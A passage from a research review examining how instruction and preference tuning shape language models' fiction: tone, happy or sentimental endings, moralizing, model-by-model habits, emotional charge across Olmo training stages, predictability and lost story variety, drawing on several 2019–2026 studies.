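StoryScope suggests that what newer models' stories lack for tragedy is moral ambiguity. Their main characters determine the outcome more often than human writers' characters do, as tragedy requires, but the models less often present those characters' choices as morally mixed. The models also more often resolve the story through inner understanding, though a tragic character may reach that too. Together, these features are more typical of a story in which someone suffers, chooses well and finds peace.

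Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, give an example of this with very dark material. In a prize-winning short story, Tom drinks on a park bench for hours. He remembers being drunk in a playground and screaming for Bella, who had disappeared, and he has nobody left to return to. Klinge and colleagues had GPT-4o reduce the story to a one-sentence premise about a parent's guilt and despair over a loss caused by negligence and addiction. GPT-4o then wrote a new story from the premise, without seeing the original. Its main character, Sam, was drunk on the couch when a car killed his five-year-old daughter. Near the end, "a flicker of resolve" stirs in him, and he thinks he might honor her memory by trying to change.

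The premise contained no hint of recovery, so GPT-4o must have added it. The child is still dead, but Sam's story ends in consolation. This is only one example, which Klinge and colleagues chose to illustrate their method, but it shows how a model can write many stories about grief, few of which are tragedies.

Measuring emotion in single sentences can't show how common this pattern is. Li and colleagues' classifier includes a label for grief, but its test set contained only four such sentences and it identified none of them. Even a perfect count of grieving sentences would not show whether the grief lasts to the end. Someone has to read the whole story to judge that, preferably with a question such as "Does anything after the loss make up for it?"

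### Melodrama

Melodrama combines intense emotion with a clear moral division, and the evidence on these two parts points in different directions. Two findings on emotional intensity do not suggest melodrama. Tian and colleagues found that GPT-4's main characters had calmer feelings than those in the films, especially in the second half. In Li and colleagues' study, the final Olmo model wrote fewer sentences of conflict, surprise or curiosity than the magazine writers whose stories it continued.

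But readers do find some model stories sentimental. Klinge and colleagues paired ten winners of a competition for very short stories with GPT-4o stories written from the same premises. They had 101 people each choose one of four definitions of kitsch and then say which story in each pair was "kitschier". People who defined kitsch as emotionally charged writing, which includes sentimentality, manipulation and stock emotions, gave 85.1% of their votes to the GPT-4o stories, compared with only 31.8% among those who defined it as bad art. The readers did not know who had written the stories, so their votes suggest that they found GPT-4o's writing competent but emotionally overdone. However, the sample of stories is small, and the human stories had all won prizes.

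StoryScope helps explain how a story can be sentimental without much conflict. The newer models nearly always express emotion through physical signs, such as a tight chest or cold sweat, where a human writer might just say that someone "felt afraid". A story in which every small worry produces a physical symptom could seem overwrought, even though a score for the intensity of the worry itself would be low.

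As for the moral division, the models' main characters are less often morally mixed (38% against 59%), so it is more often clear whether we should approve of the hero. This figure doesn't cover villains, but Nonaka and Perry's results suggest that they may be scarce. Characters with negative links were much more likely to form groups of mutual enemies in the human stories than in the models' science fiction. On a scale from 0 to 1, this clustering averaged 0.40 for the human stories and between 0.07 and 0.21 for the models. Since a melodrama needs an enemy, "sentimental" describes the default better than "melodramatic", at least for the models in these studies.

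### Moralizing

Of the four tendencies, moralizing has the most direct support in current models. The evidence includes the 25-point gap in how often narrators comment on the theme. Gemini 3 Flash also rated the machine stories higher than the human stories, on a 5-point scale, for how explicitly they stated their themes or morals (3.94 against 3.28) and how much they emphasized moral or philosophical questions (3.68 against 3.26). Russell and colleagues describe a typical case in which a grieving character's story ends with the narrator stating the lesson. Professional writers had noticed this in earlier models. *Fabula* (2026) lists "overly moralistic and predictable endings" among the complaints an earlier study collected from them.

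These questions cover more than moralizing. A narrator who says that the old house had always been a kind of memory is commenting on the theme, not giving advice on how to live. StoryScope's question about explicitness covers themes and morals together, so the share of stories that state a general lesson could be well below 77%. The results better support the broader claim that the models explain what their stories mean more often than published writers do.

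Li, Qu and Chang (2026), in *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, looked for moral lessons the user had not asked for. They ran 24 writing sessions with Gemini 3 Flash, each on a different combination of a form, such as a folktale or novel, and a topic. In every session, the user said that the hero should realize that lying was the only way to save the day. In six of the 24 sessions, a majority of the three annotators judged that the model had added a moral lesson or ethical comment.

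Five of those six sessions were on harmless topics, such as making breakfast, and one was on a sensitive topic, such as a serial killer. If moralizing were mainly a safety precaution, we would expect more of it on sensitive topics. But the difference depends on a handful of sessions, and the annotators agreed only moderately (kappa 0.45). The line about lying also invites a moral response, so the 25% rate can't be applied to ordinary requests for stories. Unlike StoryScope, the study provides evidence that a current model will sometimes moralize even when the user's instruction points away from it.

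### Differences between models

The StoryScope figures so far are averages over five models from different companies, which have a lot in common. When Russell and colleagues trained a classifier to name the exact source of a story, its most frequent errors all mistook one model for another, particularly among Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi. Measured by their answers to the questions, the human stories were on average 1.6 times as far from a model's stories as two models' stories were from each other. But the classifier was right 68% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing, so each model also has habits of its own.

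Gemini 3 Flash is the clearest exception to the claim that models write cheerful stories. The tagger marked the settings of 88% of its stories as bleak and oppressive, the highest share of any source. Yet Gemini also wrote the tidiest endings, with long passages after the climax that resolved the remaining plot threads. So a model can default to both bleak settings and comforting endings.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the most distinctive plots of the five. The intensity of events rises less over the course of its stories than in any other source, and it favors epilogues and quiet endings over a final rush of events. It honors and extends literary conventions without challenging them in 62% of its stories, compared with 39% to 56% for the other sources. In GPT-5.4's stories, gossip or rumor matters to the plot 64% of the time, compared with 44% to 55% for the other sources, and narrators often look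 back on events from years later. GPT-5.4 overturns the reader's expectations in 41% of its stories, compared with 27% to 36% for the other models, and it more often leaves a reconciliation partial or ambiguous. It seems somewhat less inclined than GPT-4 to resolve its characters' troubles, although the studies of the two models asked different questions.

DeepSeek tends to give important background early. Kimi has the fewest distinguishing habits, so it is the closest to an average of the group.

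These differences between models are in one way better evidence than the differences between models and people, because all five models answered the same prompts. Neither the choice of human authors nor the dark events in a premise can explain why Gemini's settings are bleaker than Claude's. The companies differ in pretraining data, every stage of post-training, and model size, so any of these could still be the cause.

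For *Narrative Landscape*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max, plan a story by choosing 20 elements from a list of 200. Each model did this 160 times under each of three instructions. With the basic instruction, GPT-5 used only 123 of the 200 elements across its plans, while Qwen-Max used all of them. Choices usually differed more between models than they did when the same model was told to aim for quality or creativity.

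Instructions about tone had a stronger effect. When Jung and colleagues told GPT-5 to plan as a hopeful writer or as a cynical one, it chose very different elements, but it repeated itself about equally often in both roles. A sentence in the prompt can therefore replace the model's default tone. The study recorded plans but did not measure the tone of finished stories, so it doesn't show how closely the stories would have followed the cynical plans.

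### Published authors, inferred prompts and machine tagging

Editors had accepted all of the human stories in StoryScope. Editors may reject stories that explain themselves or end too neatly, in which case the models could be closer to the average person who writes fiction than to the average person who publishes it. Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026) partly check this in *CASPER in the Machine*, which uses 200 human stories from a Reddit forum where amateurs post short fiction. They compared these with 4,400 stories that eight models wrote from prompts based on the human stories. Most of the amateurs' main characters still had unresolved questions about them at the end, while most of the models' main characters had a clear resolution. The models' characters were also more likely to change during the story.

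The preference for closure is therefore not just a product of comparing models with edited work. But the study used older, mostly small models, ranging from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to a 70-billion-parameter one, along with GPT-4o mini. A model also assigned the labels, and expert readers agreed only moderately on the categories (kappa 0.56). Amateurs may also leave a story open for less artistic reasons, such as not knowing how to end it. Brei and colleagues suggest that the models' more symbolic characters help to convey moral lessons, but they didn't measure whether the stories stated any, so their data don't show whether amateurs moralize as much as models.

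The prompts are a more serious problem for some of StoryScope's results. Russell and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to convey each human story's "essence / theme / style" in up to 120 words. One resulting prompt is for a story about Temperance Brennan, an expert on ancient bones who reluctantly helps the police examine burned remains. It specifies that the work challenges her detachment, "forever altering her perspective on the living and the dead". A model that ends this story with a change in Brennan's understanding, and has the narrator comment on life and death, is following the prompt. The human author had no such instruction. If many prompts were like this one, they could account for part of the gaps in commentary on the theme and in resolutions through understanding.

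The prompts could bias other features in the opposite direction. They include murders, illnesses and wars from the human stories, which probably makes the models' stories darker than they would be if the prompts left the subject open. This might be why Gemini's settings are bleak, while a smaller Gemini model and others set their stories in quiet villages when given a bare prompt. Tian and colleagues' prompts contained much less of the plot, so their result on endings is less open to this objection.

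Length may also affect a few features. The human stories average about 6,400 words. Claude and GPT wrote slightly more than that, but Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi averaged only about 3,000, even though the prompts specified a length. Shorter stories have less room for subplots, so the difference in subplots between people and models could be smaller among stories of similar length than the overall figures suggest. Length can't explain the whole pattern, because the classifier did equally well on stories matched in length.

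The last difficulty is that Gemini 3 Flash answered all the questions. If narrators really comment on the theme in 52% of both human and machine stories, Gemini would have to wrongly report commentary in about half of the machine stories that have none (25 of the remaining 48 percentage points) to arrive at 77%, while making no such error on the human stories. Such a large and one-sided error seems unlikely, since Gemini's answers matched those of human readers about 86% of the time in a check. But the check covered only 12 stories, so a smaller error, enough to account for a third of the gap, would be much harder to rule out.

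The two human annotators in that check agreed with each other slightly less (kappa 0.74) than either agreed with the tagger (0.91 and 0.77). Some of the questions may not have one right answer. People made the judgments in Tian and colleagues' study of arcs and Klinge and colleagues' study of sentimentality, but those studies cover GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For current models, most of the evidence about endings and morals still depends on another tuned model's labels. Having people answer just the questions about endings and lessons for a few hundred StoryScope stories would be enough to test those labels.

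## Does tuning itself shift tone and plot?

Li and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of tuning, because they had four checkpoints from the training of one model, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, continue the same stories. The stories came from three sets: 3,023 that *The New Yorker* published between 1945 and 2019, 230 that recruited writers produced from prompts in guided workshops, and 100 from StoryStar. Each checkpoint wrote five continuations from each of four cut points in every story, or about 67,000 continuations per checkpoint. They told the tuned checkpoints to finish the story and keep "the same tone, style, and narrative voice".

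### Emotion at each stage

For *The New Yorker*, the percentage of sentences with each kind of emotion changed as follows.

| Emotion | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Fear and nervousness | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
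| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

The base model writes more than twice as many conflict sentences as the magazine's authors, and the final model writes fewer than half as many as those authors. Nearly all of that fall (36 of 39 points) happens during SFT, before any preference tuning. Most of the drop in surprise and curiosity happens during DPO, the preference-tuning stage, which accounts for 12 of the 19.5 points and takes the model from above the human level to well below it. DPO also accounts for about a quarter of the rise in neutral sentences. The last stage, RLVR, changes very little.

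Losing conflict sentences, which express negative emotions such as anger and disgust, makes the text less negative. Mostly neutral sentences replace them, so the results don't show that the model becomes cheerful. Sadness and warmth both rise slightly under DPO, and the final model writes more sad sentences and fewer warm ones than the human authors do.

Li and colleagues measure emotional charge by adding conflict, surprise and curiosity. The table gives the percentage of charged sentences in each of the three sets of stories.

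| Stories continued | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 41.0 | 79.2 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 20.7 |
| Workshop | 26.5 | 44.9 | 24.3 | 20.3 | 19.5 |
| StoryStar | 23.2 | 33.4 | 25.5 | 18.4 | 17.3 |

In every row, the SFT model scores closest to the human writers, and DPO then lowers its score below theirs. This is the best evidence that the preference stage, rather than post-training in general, made this model's fiction calmer than people's. For *The New Yorker*, the SFT model's total is close partly by coincidence, because the model writes too little conflict and too much surprise, and the extra surprise offsets about half of the missing conflict.

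The effect of DPO also depends on how much of the story is left to write. Given only the first 40% of a *New Yorker* story, the SFT model wrote 42.5% charged sentences, close to the 42.0% in the human text, and DPO cut this to 22.6%. Given 90%, the SFT model wrote 29.2%, compared with 39.5% in the human endings, and DPO cut this to 20.6%. DPO therefore accounts for nearly all of the gap between model and human when most of the plot is left to write, but only about half when just the ending is left.

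Differences in sentence length make some of these figures less reliable. In the *New Yorker* continuations, the SFT model averages about 23 words per sentence and the DPO model about 16, and the share of charged sentences drops by almost 15 points. In the other two sets, sentence length hardly changes between these stages, and the drop is 4 points for the workshop stories and 7 for StoryStar. These smaller drops are a safer estimate of how DPO changed the tone.

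The base model's 47% for conflict is doubtful for the same reason. Its sentences are very long in the magazine's stories but only about 29 and 23 words long in the other two sets, where it writes about as much conflict as the human writers do (12.2% against their 11.2% for the workshop stories, and 9.7% against 9.9% for StoryStar). Its excess of surprise and curiosity is more consistent, since it writes roughly twice as much of them as the human writers in both sets.

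### How a story moves between topics

Tuning also made the stories move more evenly from one topic to the next. For *The New Yorker*, the coefficient of variation of the jumps between sentences was 0.105 for the human authors, 0.096 for the base model, 0.089 after SFT, and 0.081 after DPO and again after RLVR. SFT and DPO contributed about equally to the decline. In the workshop stories, the whole decline came at SFT, so DPO, the preference stage, doesn't have a consistent effect on this measure.

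The final model's jumps are slightly larger on average than the human authors', so the model isn't simply staying on topic. But its jumps vary less in size. The shuffling test is consistent with this, since sentence order adds 0.023 to the human authors' score but only 0.005 to the final model's.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with pairs of human and model continuations that they picked for their large gaps. In one human continuation, friends sing together in a pub, the narrator says everyone is taking a cab home, and the next sentence announces that election day has arrived. The final model, given the same opening, stays in the pub while the friends plan a street dance. In another pair, the human writer has a snorkeler enjoying the waves when a bell calls everyone back to the boat for lunch, while the model gradually builds suspense around a shadow that appears on the sand. In both pairs,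 the model writes the transitions that the human writer leaves out. Russell and colleagues similarly found that stories by five commercial models had fewer jumps in time than published fiction. The Olmo checkpoints suggest that post-training is at least partly responsible.

### Three kinds of fiction, one tone

The human sources differ by 17.8 points in charged sentences, and the base model widens that spread to about 46 points. The spread is about 12 points after SFT, under 4 after DPO, and 3.3 in the final model. The preference stage therefore removed most of the sensitivity that remained after SFT, even though the model was instructed to match the tone of what it was given.

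Style converged even more. Li and colleagues measured the difference in style between each pair of sets using squared maximum mean discrepancy, and the largest value fell from 0.61 for the human writers to 0.01 for the final model. The final model continues a story in almost the same voice whether it begins like magazine fiction or like an amateur's post.

This convergence explains why the gap between the final model and people is 20 points for the magazine and only 6 or 7 for the workshop and amateur stories. Those stories were already close to the tone the model uses for everything, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that the model adapts better to them.

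### Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Li and colleagues repeated the test on three other model families, comparing only the base model in each family with the finished, instruction-tuned one. Each cell shows the percentage of charged sentences before and after tuning, with the human figure for the same stories in parentheses.

| Model | *The New Yorker* | Workshop | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6 → 38.9 (41.0) | 43.8 → 29.1 (25.4) | 30.0 → 28.6 (22.6) |
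| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 → 35.3 (37.2) | 58.4 → 55.9 (25.4) | 57.2 → 55.8 (22.6) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.1 → 32.8 (33.1) | 48.0 → 27.9 (25.4) | 46.9 → 24.9 (22.6) |

The figure falls in all nine comparisons, although three of the drops are under 3 points and could be due to chance. Topic movement also becomes more even in all nine, by 0.001 to 0.020. So models other than Olmo also become calmer than their base models.

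But none of these three models ends up much calmer than people. On *The New Yorker* they finish within about 2 points of the human authors, and on the other two sets they finish above them. Llama's tuned version writes more than twice as many charged sentences as the StoryStar authors. Only Olmo falls well below the human level after tuning. This may reflect Olmo's training data. We can't tell from the other families which stage matters, because Li and colleagues tested only the two ends of their training.

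### Is the tuned model more or less melodramatic?

Only a comparison with the base model shows what tuning did, and in this dataset the tuned model is always less heated than its base. The difference is large for the final Olmo. Comparisons with human writers give mixed results. The final Olmo is also less heated than the magazine's authors, which might lead a critic to call it flat, but someone who compared the tuned Llama with amateur writers would conclude that tuned models overdo the emotion.

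In one workshop story, a painter wakes up after an uncanny episode in which a painted room seemed to enter ordinary life. The human writer has him smell bacon and realize that Paul is making breakfast. The base model writes, "Something was terribly wrong." The final model has him sit up with creaking joints and feel "strangely refreshed".

If melodrama needs intense emotion, post-training seems to make stories somewhat less melodramatic. But the classifier would probably miss much of the sentimentality that readers found in GPT-4o's stories, because a story can have few quarrels and still be sentimental.

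### The case that tuning is good editing

A defender of tuned models could say that a competent editor would make the same changes. Editors cut overwrought passages, smooth out erratic transitions and make the style consistent. The base model's prose is clearly overwrought, at least by this measure, so perhaps post-training corrects it.

Li and colleagues consider this reading and give two replies. One is that tuning takes the model past the human level to the muted side, leaving it "farther from human affect than the base model was". Their numbers support the overshoot but only partly support "farther". The base model is 27 percentage points above the human level for conflict, and the final model is 12 below. For surprise and curiosity, the distances are 11.5 and 8. Measured in points, only neutral sentences end farther from the human level, at 16.4 compared with 15.5 for the base model.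 Measured as ratios, conflict and surprise end slightly farther away than they started, but neutral sentences end closer.

The reply also doesn't apply to the SFT checkpoint, which is near the human level in all three sets, or to the other three families, which end near the magazine's level. Someone who saw only those models could reasonably describe post-training as editing.

Their other reply is stronger. The *New Yorker* stories were professionally edited, yet the model's style moves away from them. Over the course of training, its squared discrepancy from the human continuations rises from 0.25 to 0.52 for the magazine stories, while it falls from 0.09 to 0.02 for the workshop stories. A good editor would also treat a spare literary story differently from a chatty amateur one, but the final Olmo gives them nearly the same tone. So editing is a fairly good analogy for the early removal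 of excess, but a poor one for what DPO adds.

### What the stages can and can't establish

The step from base to SFT also changes the prompt. In the control with plain-text instructions, the wording alone accounted for about 10 of the 42 points by which the share of charged sentences fell on *The New Yorker* set. It also moved sentences from conflict to surprise and curiosity, so some of the apparent fall in conflict at SFT is due to the wording. In the other two sets, the instructions changed the share of charged sentences by less than 2 points. The control didn't test the chat format itself. The steps from SFT to DPO and from DPO to RLVR don't have this problem because all three checkpoints got identical prompts.

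All the claims about stages rest on one line of models, and the stage responsible could depend on the training data, as Karouzos and colleagues found for variety. Olmo's stages are also not cleanly separated. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the developers started the Instruct model's SFT from a Think model that had already been through SFT, so the first step in these comparisons includes two rounds of imitation. During DPO, the developers also controlled for length to make answers more concise. And because most of Olmo's preference pairs don't record a person's choices, the change at DPO is weak evidence about human raters' tastes.

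Another problem is that the opening of a story constrains its tone. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* found that models matched the emotional direction of a person's preceding turn 59% of the time, while people matched the model's 49% of the time. The emotional charge of the final Olmo's stories seems to have followed their openings very little, so this is probably a bigger problem for estimates of how hopeful or sad a model's stories are than for estimates of how emotionally charged they are.

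Li and colleagues did not ask readers whether the tuned continuations seemed flat. They call this the most important gap in their work and make no claim about quality.

### Evidence on hopefulness

Preference tuning can make fiction more positive when someone wants it to. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on the method, aimed to do this with passages from a collection of novels. One passage introduces Paul Gibson, the chairman of a board of supervisors. In one of three samples from the untuned model, he runs for the supreme court, his campaign is violent and there is an incident at a press conference. The other two samples describe him favorably. After the model was tuned on people's choices of the more positive text, its three samples call him a very intelligent man, a very nice guy and a good man, and none of them takes a dark turn.

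Raters for a general assistant don't get that instruction, but tuning can make its writing more positive anyway. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) measured the sentiment of text about different races and religions and found that the main effect of RLHF was to make it more positive for every group. The test used short prompts about groups of people, so it doesn't show how a story would develop. Still, the finding makes a shift toward hope in fiction more plausible than the Olmo results alone would.

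### Evidence on plot

The comparisons between base and tuned models that come closest to measuring plot measure how predictable a continuation is. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave models a story up to a certain sentence and had them write the next one. Sui then computed the surprise of the author's sentence and of the model's own, defined as the average of −ln *p* over the tokens, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to each token. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on *New Yorker* stories, the author's sentence was typically 2.15 times as surprising as the model's. For the tuned Instruct version, it was 2.99 times as surprising.

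The gap widened in most families, but not in Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral Small. It widened most in a small Gemma model, from 2.21 to 3.90. In the older Olmo 2 family, tuning raised the ratio by 38% in the smallest model and by only 8% in the largest, so the effect may be smaller in bigger models.

A tuned model that has become more confident in its choices will assign its own sentences higher probability whatever they contain, so a higher ratio doesn't have to mean a more conventional story. Sui therefore gives more weight to a measure of how much the preceding story raises a sentence's probability, which removes some of this advantage. On that measure, all the models follow the context more closely than the human authors do, but tuning changes the gap much less. The gap goes from −1.66 to −1.68 for the large Olmo 3 model and narrows from −1.72 to −1.56 for a small Qwen3 model. There is good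 evidence that tuned models write more confidently than base models, but the evidence that they choose more obvious plot turns is rather weak.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) followed OLMo 2 and Zephyr, another open chat model, through their training stages and also found that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest overall to the style of human texts, ahead of the tuned models.

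*Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how predictable a story's ending is, which can differ from how predictable its sentences are. After each sentence of a story, Qwen3-32B wrote 100 possible endings, and a smaller model checked whether each one matched the events that followed. Once at least 80% of the story was known, 61% of the guesses were still wrong for *New Yorker* stories, compared with 38% for StoryStar, 31% for the workshop stories and 22% for stories by the ten best models on a creative-writing leaderboard. Five expert readers rated the tension in six generated stories, and their ranking broadly agreed with the measure (a correlation of 0.66), but six stories are too few to say much.

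The endings of the top models' stories are therefore easier to guess than the endings of amateur writers' stories. But Sui and colleagues didn't test any base models, so tuning is only one possible explanation. Qwen, the model that guesses the endings, is also tuned. If tuned models share a default ending, Qwen may guess it easily because it would have written the same one. The gap would then be larger than it would be with human guessers.

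None of these studies counts how often a base model and its tuned version end stories happily or state a moral, so Tian and colleagues' suggestion that RLHF explains GPT-4's happy endings is still untested. The continuations that Li and colleagues archived could be used for a test. Their tuned checkpoints were instructed to finish each story, so people could label the endings from the SFT and DPO models and see whether the preference stage made them more hopeful.

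## How much variety is lost, and at which stage?

There is more evidence on whether tuning makes a model's stories alike than on whether it makes them end happily, partly because software can compare stories without anyone having to define a happy ending. The debate started in 2022, when a researcher reported on an online forum that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 often gave the same answer to prompts that have many good ones. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, for example, the model strongly favored 97. The researcher called this mode collapse and blamed RLHF. But OpenAI later disclosed that it had trained the model by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated answers, not by RLHF. When others tried the same prompt on text-davinci-003, which had been through RLHF, it did not settle on 97. On some prompts, the base model was the most predictable of the three.

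These tests measured only a model's uncertainty about the next token. They couldn't show whether its stories were becoming more alike, because a model could have high uncertainty at every word and still end every story with a wedding.

Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, compared whole stories by three OpenAI models, which each answered 1,458 prompts. The prompts described authors of different education, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation, and asked for a story, a folktale or a political allegory. Hamilton then used software to group stories with similar vocabulary. Most stories by the two older models fit no clear group, but those by gpt-3.5-turbo, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT, formed many groups. One group's typical words were "kofi, tree, village, man". The names Amara, Rachel and Mary kept appearing, whatever author the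 prompt described.

All three models were already tuned, so the study can't show how varied a base model's stories would have been. It also gives little reason to single out RLHF. The oldest model had only instruction tuning and the next one had RLHF as well, yet the software couldn't group most of either model's stories. The repetition became obvious only in the third model, which OpenAI had trained further for conversation.

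### Fifty stories from one idea

*Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) compared base models directly with their tuned versions. The researchers took 53 story ideas from a Reddit forum, with 50 human stories for each. They prompted each model with an idea and the first 20 tokens of each of its human stories in turn. They needed these openings because base models given only the idea often produced repetitive text or something other than a story. The openings also added variety that the models hadn't produced themselves, which should make a loss of variety harder to detect.

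The tuned versions of all five models wrote less varied stories than the base versions, in both wording and meaning. The models came from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and OLMo families and had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 lost the least variety.

Peeperkorn and colleagues also measured precision and recall. They drew a region around each story's embedding, reaching as far as its third-nearest neighbor. Precision is the share of a model's stories that fall inside the region around at least one human story, and recall is the share of human stories that fall inside the region around at least one of the model's stories. Tuning raised precision and lowered recall, so a tuned model's story was more likely to resemble a human one, but its stories as a whole covered less of the range of human stories.

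Peeperkorn and colleagues also tested the intermediate checkpoints for two generations of OLMo. SFT and DPO both reduced variety, DPO had a much larger effect on recall, and RLVR had little effect. They conclude that training on human preferences is particularly bad for variety. Much of the loss did happen during the DPO stage, but the experiment didn't vary the preference data, so it doesn't show that human preferences were responsible.

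### Two versions of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues found a different pattern in the newer Olmo 3 models. They tested the 7-billion-parameter Think and Instruct versions on 15 sets of prompts, including news summaries, programming and fiction. The two versions differ mainly in their training data. For SFT, the Think model was trained on about 2.3 million answers from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct model was then trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several generations of GPT.

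The table shows the change in variety at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety. Variety here is the mean embedding distance between answers to the same prompt, averaged over all 15 sets.

| Version | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

DPO removes almost six times as much variety from the Instruct model as from the Think model, although both end up at about the same level. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to how much variety the Think model has already lost by the end of SFT, which leaves little for DPO to remove.

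The Instruct model's 38-point loss is a net figure. Its SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, so variety first fell to 38% of the base level and then rose to 62%. The second round of SFT, which used more varied sources, restored 24 of the 62 points lost in the first. However, because the two models started SFT from different checkpoints, the comparison suggests but does not prove that the data determine where variety is lost.

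These averages are a poor guide to fiction. On 500 story prompts from the Reddit forum that Peeperkorn and colleagues used, the two versions behaved almost identically. The table shows the effective number of different stories among 16 (the Vendi score) and how often a judge model preferred the tuned model's story to the base model's.

| Stage | Think: effective stories | Think: wins against base | Instruct: effective stories | Instruct: wins against base |
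|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.9 | – | 6.9 | – |
| SFT | 2.9 | 96.8% | 3.2 | 93.1% |
| DPO | 2.6 | 98.0% | 2.8 | 96.9% |
| RLVR | 2.6 | 97.3% | 2.6 | 97.3% |

In both versions of Olmo 3, most of the loss of variety in fiction happens during SFT. Measured by embedding distance, SFT removes 56% of the base model's variety in the Think version and 49% in the Instruct version, while DPO, the stage that trains on comparisons, removes 6% and 9%.

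This seems to contradict the results for the older OLMo models. The SFT data may well explain part of the difference, and the prompts may explain another part. If the Olmo 3 base model sometimes responded to a story idea with something other than a story, as base models did when Peeperkorn and colleagues left out the opening words, its output would look more varied and the first tuning stage would seem to remove more variety than it did. The two studies also used different sampling temperatures. Peeperkorn and colleagues' strongest evidence against DPO comes from a measure that pools stories from all the prompts, whereas Karouzos and colleagues compared only answers to the same prompt.

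A third set of models falls between these two. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tested versions of Llama 3.1 at hide-and-seek against an opponent that could see the model's probabilities and always searched the most likely hiding place. The score is the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, and a random player would average about 71. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 51. Versions trained with the open Tülu 3 recipe scored 6 after SFT, −30 after DPO, and −34 after the final reinforcement learning stage. SFT lowered the score by 45 points and DPO by another 36, so both stages made the model much more predictable. Choosing a hiding place is far simpler than writing a story, but in both tasks a model with many acceptable options may keep picking the same one.

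In all three studies, SFT and DPO both reduce variety, and the last stage changes it relatively little. How much of the loss comes from SFT and how much from DPO depends on the model and the task, so mode collapse is not an effect of preference tuning alone.

### How alike are the stories?

An effective number of 2.6 is about what we would expect from 16 variations on one story, so it doesn't require two or three separate plots. Karouzos and colleagues report a mean distance of about 0.20 between the final models' stories, which is a similarity of 0.80. If 16 stories all resembled one another to exactly that degree, the largest eigenvalue would be (1 + 15 × 0.80) / 16 ≈ 0.81, the other fifteen would be 0.0125 each, and the Vendi score would be 2.7. However, the reported result is an average over 500 prompts, so it can't rule out a few distinct plots for some of them.

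Karouzos and colleagues used a sampling temperature of 0.6, and these absolute numbers might be higher at a more typical temperature, but the low temperature doesn't explain the drop. Across all 15 sets of prompts, the base model's answers were only 11% less varied at the study's settings than at the settings recommended for that model, and Peeperkorn and colleagues found a loss of variety at a temperature of 1. A more serious limitation is that the Olmo 3 results come from 7-billion-parameter models, and no comparable stage-by-stage test of stories exists for the much larger models that most people use.

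Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think model's answers are alike because it reasons before answering. Suppressing the reasoning generally did not restore variety, though the effective number of stories rose slightly, from 2.6 to 2.8. The model may settle on a familiar outline while it plans, but most of the narrowing remains when it writes without planning.

### Better stories, fewer kinds of story

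The win rates suggest that tuning improved the stories even as it reduced their variety. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the final models' stories to the base model's 97% of the time. It might favor prose like its own, because it is also a tuned model, but such a lopsided result probably reflects a real improvement, especially if some of the base model's answers weren't proper stories. The win rates are weaker evidence about DPO, because the SFT models already won 93% and 97% of their comparisons with the base model, which leaves almost no room for a later stage to show an improvement.

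The trade is easier to see in six other Olmo 3 models, which the Allen Institute trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO. They kept between 6.7 and 7.0 effective stories, essentially all of the base model's variety, but won only 49% to 55% of comparisons with it. These models earned rewards mostly for things like correct mathematics and working code, and their training seems to have taught them little about fiction, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning is a safe way to train a storyteller.

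Some of the variety that tuning removes is worth losing. If a base model answers a mathematics question with one right answer and fifteen different wrong ones, training that removes the errors also makes its answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing by measuring variety among the correct answers alone. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained when they counted only correct solutions, and the rest came from eliminating mistakes. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained.

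They couldn't do this for stories, which have no correct answer. A rough equivalent would be to have readers discard the incoherent stories from both models and then measure the variety of the rest. Until someone does that, the drop from 6.9 to 2.6 is best treated as an upper estimate of how many good kinds of story these models stopped writing.

### Original poems and pleasant ones

Readers may not prefer the base model's writing even when they recognize what it does well. West and Potts asked people to compare four-line poems by the Llama 3.1 base model and two tuned versions of it. They held contests on four topics (coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones), with five poems from each model. In separate groups of comparisons, 720 in all, readers judged which of two poems was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred.

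| Model | Most original poem | Most pleasant poem | Preferred poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
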